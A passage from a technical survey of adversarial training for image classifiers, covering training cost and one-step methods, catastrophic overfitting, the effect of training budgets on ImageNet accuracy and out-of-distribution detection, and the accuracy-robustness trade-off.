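The same paper gives 55 minutes for standard training, which would make PGD-10 about 37 times slower. The extra passes can't explain a gap that large. The work outside the search took 214 minutes in the PGD-10 run, about four times as long as the entire standard run, so the standard run probably made far fewer updates. The full PGD-10 run took 9.5 times as long as those 214 minutes.

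Shafahi and colleagues compared runs with the same number of training steps. On CIFAR-100, standard training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 took 2,053 and PGD-7 took 5,157. Each search step therefore added about 621 minutes to the run, or 77% of the standard training time. This is plausible because a search step needs gradients only for the pixels and doesn't load images or update weights. PGD-7 took 6.4 times as long as standard training. It would have taken 8 times as long if each search step were as slow as an ordinary training step.

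With heavily optimised code, training time was almost proportional to the number of passes per batch. Wong and colleagues measured 13.1, 25.4 and 104.9 seconds per epoch for methods that make one, two and eight passes. For k attack steps, a slowdown between 1 + 0.75k and 1 + k is a reasonable forecast on one or two GPUs. A team can narrow this range by timing a few hundred training steps at k = 1 and k = 5 and fitting a line through the two results.

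The ratio of adversarial to standard training time changes with the number of GPUs. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, splitting each batch of 256 images across either 2 or 8 GPUs.

| Training | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours |
| One search step | 2.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
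| Seven search steps | 9.1 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Seven steps relative to standard | 7.6 times | 4.3 times |

Goodwin and colleagues describe seven-step adversarial training as taking roughly twice as long as standard training, but that figure compares adversarial training on 8 GPUs with standard training on 2. On equal hardware, adversarial training takes a little over four times as long.

The ratio still fell from 7.6 to 4.3, which can be explained with a simple model. Suppose that training takes a fixed time F plus a time c for each pass in a step. The standard and seven-step results give c = 1.13 hours and F = 0.07 hours on 2 GPUs, and c = 0.33 hours and F = 0.37 hours on 8 GPUs. With four times as many GPUs, the passes ran 3.4 times faster, but the fixed time grew. It probably includes loading images and combining the weight gradients from all the GPUs, which the search steps don't repeat.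 On 8 GPUs, the fixed time is about half of the standard run and an eighth of the seven-step run.

So the lower ratio mostly reflects an inefficient baseline. Seven-step training used 18 GPU-hours on 2 GPUs and 24 on 8. Adding GPUs shortens training time but raises the bill for anyone who pays by the GPU-hour.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for a weight update can also produce the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Their "free" algorithm uses both:

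1. It takes a batch and adds the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. It makes one forward-backward pass, which yields gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. It updates the weights, moves each value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips δ to the budget.
4. It repeats the second and third steps on the same batch, m times in all, before it takes the next batch.

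The number of epochs is divided by m, so the total number of passes matches standard training. Each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since the algorithm computed it. On CIFAR-10, with a large network, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
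| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 beat PGD-7 on both clean and robust accuracy and took 780 minutes instead of 5,157.

Free training adds no training time only if the standard schedule is long enough to divide by m. Wong and colleagues shortened every schedule as far as they could while still reaching 45% robust accuracy. PGD-7 needed 10 epochs and took 17.5 minutes. Free training with m = 8 needed 80 epochs' worth of passes and took 17.4 minutes, so it no longer had an advantage.

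Later tests also found a loss of clean accuracy. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, schedule and data, and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, free training matched the 44.3% robust accuracy of plain PGD training in less than a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was 75.2%, against 85.4% for PGD.

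### One step from a random start

One-step search had a poor reputation before 2020 because models trained with it failed completely against PGD. Wong and colleagues found that the starting point largely caused this failure. Their version draws each value of δ at random between −ε and ε, takes one step of size 1.25ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result. This takes two passes per batch.

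With ε = 8 and a step of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, a positive gradient moves a perturbation value from +3 to +13, and clipping brings it back to +8. A value that starts at −7 ends at +3, inside the range. About three in eight random starts end inside the range, and the rest end at its edge. From a zero start with a step of 8, every value ends at −8 or +8, or stays at 0 where the gradient is zero. A step of 16 has the same effect, because it reaches the edge from any starting point.

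These details decided whether training worked. Wong and colleagues tested each model on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step PGD attack and ten random restarts.

| Search during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, zero start | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8, start from previous batch's δ | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
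| One step of 16, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues say one-step training is as effective as PGD training, and it does match the original PGD-7 model's 45.8% robust accuracy. But their own PGD-7 run, which used the same acceleration techniques, was 4.6 points more robust than the best one-step run and took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Those techniques saved more time than the faster search did. The original PGD-7 training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. A learning rate that rises once and falls once allows far fewer epochs, and half-precision arithmetic makes each pass faster. Part of the gain came from using a smaller network in the new runs. The learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic also speed up standard training, so they shorten adversarial training without reducing the ratio between the two training times.

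On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, one-step training reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four GPUs. Free training took 52 hours to reach the same accuracy. Goodwin and colleagues found that one-step models trained with an ℓ2 budget were more accurate than seven-step models under small attacks but less accurate under large ones.

### Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

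PGD normally starts again from the clean image in every epoch and discards the perturbation it found in the epoch before. Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations made for the model of one epoch kept more than 93% of their effect on the model of a neighbouring epoch. Starting each search from the previous epoch's perturbation therefore strengthens the attack over successive epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch accumulated over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step search from the clean image.

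ATTA stores a perturbation for every training image. Training shifts and flips images at random, so a stored perturbation would land on the wrong pixels the next time the image is used. ATTA reverses the shift and flip before it stores the perturbation, which raised robust accuracy from 42.6% to 51.0%. The weights also change a lot early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so ATTA discards them all every ten epochs.

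| Search on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

One-step ATTA trained 15 times faster than PGD-10, although the number of passes per update predicts a speedup of only 11/2 = 5.5. Ten-step ATTA (last row) makes as many passes per update as PGD-10 but still trained 2.9 times faster, so that part of the gain must come from a shorter schedule or faster code. The remaining factor of 5.1 comes from using fewer attack steps and is close to the predicted 5.5.

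ATTA also works with TRADES, which matters for detectors that build on TRADES, such as HALO. Three-step ATTA reached 56.4% robust accuracy in 320 minutes, while PGD-10 reached 56.6% in 2,028 minutes.

The stored perturbations take up memory. CIFAR-10 needs about 150 million values, which is easy to hold, but ImageNet at full resolution would need nearly 200 billion. Reuse also depends on seeing the same image again soon. If an outlier collection is so large that each image appears only once or twice, the search has no useful starting point.

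### Catastrophic overfitting

The zero robust accuracies of one-step training share a cause that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A model trains normally for many epochs and is reasonably robust to PGD. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises.

Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the narrow range of training perturbations. A network trained only on perturbations with the values −ε, 0 and ε can learn to resist just those values. When they attacked a collapsed model with PGD, the successful perturbations contained many values in between.

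Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse closely by retraining a one-step model on CIFAR-10 and saving its weights every 100 batches. An epoch has about 390 batches. Two consecutive saves looked like this:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
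| Agreement between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row gives the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. By the end, the one-step search no longer found a harmful direction, so the model was in effect training on clean images.

Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the path, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%. Because the training loss hardly changes in that direction, training does little to move the weights back.

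In the logs, the collapse looks like good news. Clean accuracy jumps, accuracy under the training attack rises, and the loss looks normal. An unexplained jump in clean accuracy during one-step training is therefore a reason to test the model at once. Earlier signs exist but are easy to miss:

- The agreement between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before the collapse in Pan's runs. That is less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can miss it.
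- A few training perturbations start to lower the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and reports that they appear before the collapse.

The standard safeguard is to test the model regularly with a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on a single training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy fell suddenly. Stopping early only partly rescued their failed zero-start run, which reached 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy. The test attack also has to be strong enough. In Pan's runs, robust accuracy measured with a 3-step attack rose to 86%, but PGD-10 defeated the same model. Testing 1,000 held-out images with PGD-10 after each epoch adds only about 10% to the passes of one-step training on CIFAR-10.

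### Preventing the collapse, and the best recent results

*SORA* (2026) sorts the preventive methods by strategy. Some add randomness, as Wong and colleagues did. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and drops the clipping step. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also reports that this combination prevents the collapse. Others add a penalty to the loss, adapt the step size during training, or start from perturbations saved earlier in the run. One such penalty is based on the abnormal examples, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that it is effective and adds negligible computation.

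Pan and Yao's benchmark compares these methods under equal conditions. The results below are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
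| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |

GradAlign penalises disagreement between the gradients at neighbouring points. It works, but it takes 81% as long as PGD. LIET withholds label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs of a whole batch. Both come within half a point of the best PGD result and take about 40% as long as PGD.

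Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds against PGD training in the table's first row. PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final model, is a fairer comparison, and it does slightly better than every one-step method listed.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how much a method varies between runs. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs was 5.3 points for the random-start method and 25 points for another method, ELLE, which probably means that some runs collapsed. For a team that plans to train only once, this spread matters as much as the average.

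Pan's own remedy closes most of the remaining gap. A running average moves slowly. Each update shifts it by only 0.05% of the distance to the current weights, so a collapse that takes 75 batches contributes less than 4% to it. In Pan's runs the average kept its robustness throughout the collapse. The remedy uses it as a backup:

1. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images.
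2. If accuracy has dropped too far below the best value so far, it replaces the weights with their running average.
3. Training continues, with at most five such resets, at least three epochs apart.

Pan applied the resets to a one-step method with strong penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the resets was 50.45%, level with weight-averaged PGD. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.15%, slightly above the multi-step result, with about half the training time. The resets don't work for plain one-step training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

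### Cheap searches and OOD detection

All of these gains are in classification accuracy. No published study appears to have tested whether a detector trained with one of these faster searches withstands attacks on its OOD scores. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used PGD-10 to train HALO and its closest competitors, and the adversarially trained models in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues were also trained with PGD. The closest precedent is the optional one-step term in deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested only on unaltered inputs and with a much smaller budget.

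One measurement gives some reason to think that shorter attacks could be enough for training. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked a finished HALO model, perturbing ID and OOD inputs together. AUROC was 63.1% after 5 steps and 61.8% after 120, so the short attack did nearly as much damage as the long one. However, that model was trained with PGD-10, and a model trained with one-step attacks might be smooth only along the direction of its own training attack.

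The speedup would also be smaller than in classification, because HALO's five loss passes would remain. With one search step on each set, HALO would need 7 passes per update instead of 25, which would cut the time by a factor of 3.6, from 75 minutes to about 21.

Catastrophic overfitting is the larger worry, because the outlier search could collapse even if the ID search does not. Robust accuracy on ID images would then stay high while OOD→ID attacks succeeded. A team that tries a low-compute search should therefore attack the OOD score after every epoch, in both directions and with at least ten steps.

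Goodwin and colleagues suggest one-step training for early experiments and multi-step training for the final model. Using this approach for a detector first requires training the same small model both ways and comparing AUROC under a 40-step attack. At HALO's scale, the two training runs would take less than two hours on one GPU.

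## Choosing the training strength: losses measured at fifteen settings

The perturbation budget ε sets the strength of adversarial training. It has almost no effect on training time, because a three-step search makes three passes whether it can change each pixel by up to 1/255 or 8/255. It strongly affects clean accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. On ImageNet, the smallest budgets leave both almost unchanged, but a budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy by 21 points and detection AUROC by 18.

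### One network, fifteen strengths

These figures come from Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 56 ImageNet models with the same architecture, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50. They adapted the models from a collection that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) assembled for *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* to study the effects of training. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded models with even small changes to the architecture, such as a different activation function, because readers could mistake the effect of the change for an effect of training. They also excluded models trained on extra images, which matters for OOD detection too because those images might show objects that the detector is supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

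Fifteen of the 56 models differ only in their training budget. Ten have ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5, and five have ℓ∞ budgets. The model with ε = 0 is a standard model trained by the same procedure, so it is the natural baseline. The other fourteen were trained against a three-step PGD search.

Krumpl and colleagues list the ℓ∞ budgets as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, in units of 1/255 of the pixel range, so "4.0" means 4/255. The ℓ2 budgets use a 0-to-1 pixel scale, on which an ℓ∞ limit of 4 would let an attacker replace the whole image.

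They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each model. The detectors include the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. Others clip unusually large activations or measure the distance to the nearest training images. Eight OOD sets supplied the unfamiliar inputs:

- two near-OOD sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO;
- three far-OOD sets, of plants and animals, textures, and general web photographs;
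- two "extreme" sets, of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing;
- one set of synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Many OOD detectors have their own settings, and the usual values suit standard models. Krumpl and colleagues retuned these settings for each model on held-out ID and OOD images. A team that keeps the defaults after adversarial training could lose more detection performance than Krumpl and colleagues measured.

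### Accuracy and detection at each budget

The table gives nine of the fifteen settings from Krumpl and colleagues. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all 168 combinations of a detector and an OOD set.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0) | 75.90% | 88.90% | 42.27% | 3.50% |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.86% | 88.53% | 44.48% | 2.21% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.22% | 87.50% | 48.06% | 1.58% |
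| ℓ2, 1 | 70.50% | 85.99% | 51.61% | 3.35% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.86% | 79.85% | 65.71% | 9.06% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 87.25% | 48.39% | 1.23% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.13% | 83.42% | 58.99% | 4.80% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.94% | 80.26% | 65.47% | 8.92% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.55% | 70.62% | 73.24% | 13.28% |

At a training strength of 4/255, the average detector lets through 6,547 of every 10,000 OOD inputs, compared with 4,227 on the standard model, so adversarial training adds 2,320 misses. The classifier correctly labels 6,394 of every 10,000 in-distribution (ID) inputs, 1,196 fewer than the standard model's 7,590.

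Which loss matters more depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the model trained at 4/255 misses about 23 more OOD inputs and mislabels about 1,180 more ID inputs. The detector would flag some of the mislabelled inputs, so fewer than 1,180 would reach the user, but where OOD inputs are rare, most of the additional errors still come from the classifier.

Up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most about one point and AUROC by about half a point. The figures fluctuate within this range. For example, AUROC is 88.50% at 0.01, 88.37% at 0.03 and 88.86% at 0.05. The ε = 0 model and a model trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe, both without attacks, differ by 0.29 points of accuracy and 0.17 points of AUROC, so differences of this size are weak evidence of an effect of ε.

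Later increases in the budget cost much more, partly because they are larger. The five ℓ∞ budgets double each time, and the loss grows with each doubling:

| Increase in ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy lost | Per 1/255 | AUROC lost | Per 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5/255 | 2.15 | 4.3 | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| 0.5/255 to 1/255 | 1.62 | 3.2 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 2.44 | 2.4 |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 5.19 | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.6 |
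| 4/255 to 8/255 | 9.39 | 2.3 | 9.64 | 2.4 |

The accuracy loss per 1/255 of budget shrinks slightly as the budget grows. The AUROC loss per 1/255 also shrinks at first, then rises again in the last step. There is no safe range of budgets followed by a sudden collapse, although the curve would seem to drop sharply on a chart with a logarithmic axis. A budget of 4/255 lowers accuracy by about 12 points because it is large, and halving it to 2/255 recovers a little under half of that.

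### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training give nearly the same results when the models have similar accuracy. For example, the models trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 differ by 1.1 points in accuracy, 0.4 in AUROC, 0.2 in FPR95 and 0.1 in ECE. Across the fifteen models, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96. For this architecture, the loss in accuracy therefore predicts the average loss in detection fairly well. A loss of 12 or 13 points of accuracy goes with a loss of about 9 points of AUROC.

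The prediction fails for individual detectors. Krumpl and colleagues calculated the same kind of correlation with each detector and type of OOD input treated separately, and it was only 0.38 for the adversarially trained models. As accuracy falls, AUROC falls steeply for confidence scores such as the maximum softmax probability but only modestly for some distance-based detectors.

The effect of an ℓ2 budget also depends on image size, so a team cannot expect the same budget to give the same protection or accuracy loss at a different size. The models take 224 × 224 colour images, which have 150,528 values. Moving every value by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 3.04, so an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows almost everything that an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows. It also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. Training against this stronger attacker reduced accuracy more, to 62.86% instead of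 69.13%. On a small CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 budget of 3 would allow a far larger total change than moving every value by 8/255.

### The model that the team would otherwise use

All the losses so far are relative to a plain standard model, which few teams would train today. Newer training recipes reach higher accuracy, but many of them damage post-hoc detection. In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained with the TorchVision library's second-generation recipe reached 80.92% accuracy but an AUROC of only 74.33%, about the same as with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 5. Its ECE was 41.27%.

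A team that replaced this model with the one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1 would lose about 10 points of accuracy but gain almost 12 points of AUROC. The standard model detects OOD inputs better still, so the gain doesn't come from adversarial training as such. AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, did better than the standard model on both measures, with 77.63% accuracy and an AUROC of 89.72%. To calculate its own loss, the team would first need to measure its current model with the detector it plans to use.

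### Calibration improves before it gets worse

Expected calibration error falls from 3.50% at ε = 0 to 1.58% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, then rises to 3.35% at 1 and 12.65% at 5. With ℓ∞ budgets, the lowest error is 1.23%, at 0.5/255.

The likely reason is that adversarial training lowers confidence. Standard networks tend to be overconfident, so a small budget removes some of the excess, while a larger one makes the model underconfident. Krumpl and colleagues do not report whether each model is overconfident or underconfident, but this explanation fits the underconfidence that Ledda and colleagues measured in adversarially trained ImageNet models.

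If all the gaps are in the expected direction, the standard model has an average confidence of about 79% and an accuracy of 76%, while the model trained at 4/255 has an average confidence of about 55% and an accuracy of 64%. Adversarial training would then have lowered confidence by twice as much as accuracy. The standard model and the one with an ℓ2 budget of 1 have almost equal ECE, but under the same assumption the standard model is slightly overconfident and the other is slightly underconfident.

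Calibration is a weak reason to choose one budget over another. Dividing all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data raises or lowers a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. A team that only wants better-calibrated confidences on clean inputs can try this in minutes, while the three-step search roughly quadruples training time.

Good calibration does not guarantee good detection either. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.33 between ECE and AUROC among the adversarially trained models, and a correlation close to zero for most other kinds of training. The ℓ∞ model with the lowest ECE in the series had a lower AUROC than the standard model and missed about 6 more OOD inputs in every 100.

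### Reading the ± figures

Krumpl and colleagues report each detection result with a ± figure, such as an AUROC of 88.90 ± 10.22 for the standard model. This figure is the standard deviation over the 168 combinations of detector and OOD set, so it measures how much the result varies with the detector and the kind of unfamiliar input. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs, because they trained only one model at each setting.

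The drop from 88.90 to 80.26 is smaller than the ± figure, but that is not a reason to dismiss it, because both averages cover the same detectors and OOD sets and most of the variation is common to both. With small differences, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and read too much into them. A drop of half a point may not be a real effect even though it is averaged over 168 results, because all of those results depend on the same two training runs.

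The spread in FPR95 narrows from 28 points for the standard model to 16 points at 8/255, where the average is 73%. On the standard model, some combinations detect nearly all OOD inputs and others miss most of them. The spread is probably narrower at 8/255 because many of the combinations that worked on the standard model no longer do.

A team that deploys one detector should look for results on that detector rather than the average. Across all 56 models, the type of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of model and detector 21%, the model alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. The average detector is weaker than one a careful team would choose, so its 42% miss rate on the standard model is higher than such a team would see.

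### Models that never trained to detect anything

None of the 56 models was trained for OOD detection. The adversarially trained ones learned from attacked ID images to make their label predictions robust, and their training objective included no outliers. The table therefore shows the losses from making a classifier robust and then adding a post-hoc detector. It does not cover ALOE, ATOM or HALO, which train directly on outliers and could recover part of the detection loss or add to the accuracy loss.

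Krumpl and colleagues also tested the detectors only on unaltered inputs, so their results don't show the benefits of each budget. Gavrikov and Keuper attacked the models in their collection, but they targeted only the predicted labels, with a budget of only 0.5/255. They kept it small because models without adversarial training fail so easily. No one has measured how well the OOD scores of these fifteen models withstand an attack, and the best evidence on that question comes from smaller images.

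The results may also differ for other architectures. Krumpl and colleagues added a check with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, but none had gone through adversarial training.

### An earlier series of eight models

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, had already tested eight adversarially trained ResNet-50 models with ℓ2 budgets. They also found that a weak attack during training hardly changes detection and that a strong one damages it badly. Both groups cite the same source for their adversarially trained models, so their results probably don't come from separate training runs, although they measured detection differently.

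Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should reject every input that the model gets wrong, including misclassified ID images, and accept every input that the model gets right. They set the threshold so that it accepts 99% of the training images that the model classifies correctly. The detection error rate at this threshold, DER99, is the share of test images that the detector handles wrongly:

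`DER = (correct predictions rejected + wrong predictions accepted) / all test images`

Suppose the model labels 600 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the detector rejects 30 of those 600 and accepts 250 of the 400 that the model gets wrong. The DER is (30 + 250)/1,000, or 28%. On an OOD set every prediction is wrong, so the DER is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

They averaged DER99 over eight test sets. Four contain OOD images, one of textures, one of plants and animals, and two of scenes. The other four show ImageNet classes in ordinary validation photographs, newly collected photographs, corrupted images, and drawings or other renditions.

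With the maximum softmax probability as the score, DER99 was 15.32 percentage points worse at an ℓ2 budget of 1 than on the standard model. For the same budget, Krumpl and colleagues report a drop of only 2.9 points in AUROC and a rise of 9.3 points in FPR95. Several differences could explain the gap:

- DER99 charges the detector for accepting misclassified ID images, and a less accurate classifier produces more of them.
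- A threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images is looser than one that accepts 95%, and AUROC averages over all thresholds.
- Krumpl and colleagues average over 21 detectors, some of which suffer less from adversarial training than the maximum softmax probability does.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors, and the maximum softmax probability was almost always the best on the robust models, so switching to another would not have helped much.

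The loss from an ℓ2 budget of 1 therefore looks moderate under FPR95, which is enough for a team that only wants to catch foreign objects, but much larger under a metric like DER99, which a team should use if the detector also needs to catch the classifier's own mistakes.

### The budgets that cost little are very small

An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, changes each value by 0.07 of one step on the 0–255 scale. Concentrated on a single value, it allows a change of 25 steps, which affects the colour of only one pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 is half a step, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. The attacks on OOD scores described earlier mostly used 8/255, sixteen times as much, and training at 0.5/255 does not prepare a model for them.

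A team should therefore decide what an attacker could plausibly change before looking up the loss. The losses change fairly evenly between neighbouring settings, so interpolation gives usable estimates for budgets that were not measured. For a ResNet-50 at 3/255, for example, the estimates are an accuracy of about 66.5% and an average AUROC of about 82%.

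## Why clean accuracy falls and how much can be recovered

Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered the clean accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the previous section by about 12 points. Whether a team can recover them depends on the cause. If accuracy and robustness conflict in the image data, no budget will help. If the cause is too little data or a poorly designed training objective, the drop should shrink as those improve. On CIFAR-10 it has shrunk to a few points for the best robust models, with a very large amount of computation. On ImageNet it is still large.

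### A dataset in which no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial dataset where the loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. They use p = 0.95 as their example.
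- The d weak features each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The feature x₁ alone is right only 95% of the time, so a standard classifier does best by relying on the weak features.

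An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot flip the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without it.

Something in between might seem possible, such as 99% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it isn't. Any classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

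`p / (1 − p) · δ`

The proof is short:

1. Call an example typical if x₁ matches its label (95% of examples) and odd if it doesn't (5%). Let e_t and e_o be the classifier's error rates on typical and odd examples. Its standard error is 0.95·e_t + 0.05·e_o.
2. The attack gives the weak features of one class the values they would have in the other. An attacked typical example then has x₁ pointing to its true label and the weak features pointing to the opposite one. An unattacked odd example of the opposite class looks exactly the same.
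3. The classifier cannot tell these two apart, so whenever it is right about one it is wrong about the other. Its accuracy on attacked typical examples is therefore e_o. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked odd examples is e_t.
4. Robust accuracy under this attack is 0.95·e_o + 0.05·e_t.

With δ = 1%, the classifier can misclassify at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% of odd examples, and only if it makes no errors on typical ones. Its robust accuracy is then at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. Each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points. More data would not raise these limits, because the bound applies to every possible classifier.

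Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images with a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Standard training on only the strongly related pixels produced a robust model, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is limited to two digits and a linear model.

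People are an obvious counterexample to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since they recognise photographs and a change of 8/255 doesn't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use brittle features that people ignore.

### The distance between real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image datasets are not like this artificial one. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.031 on this scale is about 8/255.

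| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker who alters two images of different classes can't make them identical.

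If the smallest distance between classes is 2r, a classifier can in principle label every image correctly even after an attacker moves it by less than r. The classifier gives each input the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image of a dog starts at least 2r from any image of a cat, so after the attack it is still closer to the dogs. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy, and that the toy dataset is misleading because its two classes overlap.

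The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems because ℓ∞ distance records only the largest single difference between two images, whereas the attack in the toy dataset makes tiny shifts in thousands of features at once. A sample from the toy dataset would easily pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness conflict there. With 10,000 weak features, any two examples of opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attacker's shift of 0.06.

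Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes knowledge of every image that could belong to a class, while their measurements cover only the images in the dataset. They also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, which shows that a network can represent such a classifier. It is still unclear how to train one from a limited set of images.

Their own training runs on CIFAR-10 show how far current methods are from doing so. The adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, while a standard network fell from 100% to 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was right on about 93% of the training images and 43.5% of the test images. It was therefore both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones.

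Dropout, which helps networks generalise by switching off a random share of their units at each training step, recovered some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The best standard model had a clean accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, the most robust TRADES model gained 3.7 points of robust accuracy but only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, which remained about 9 points below the standard model's.

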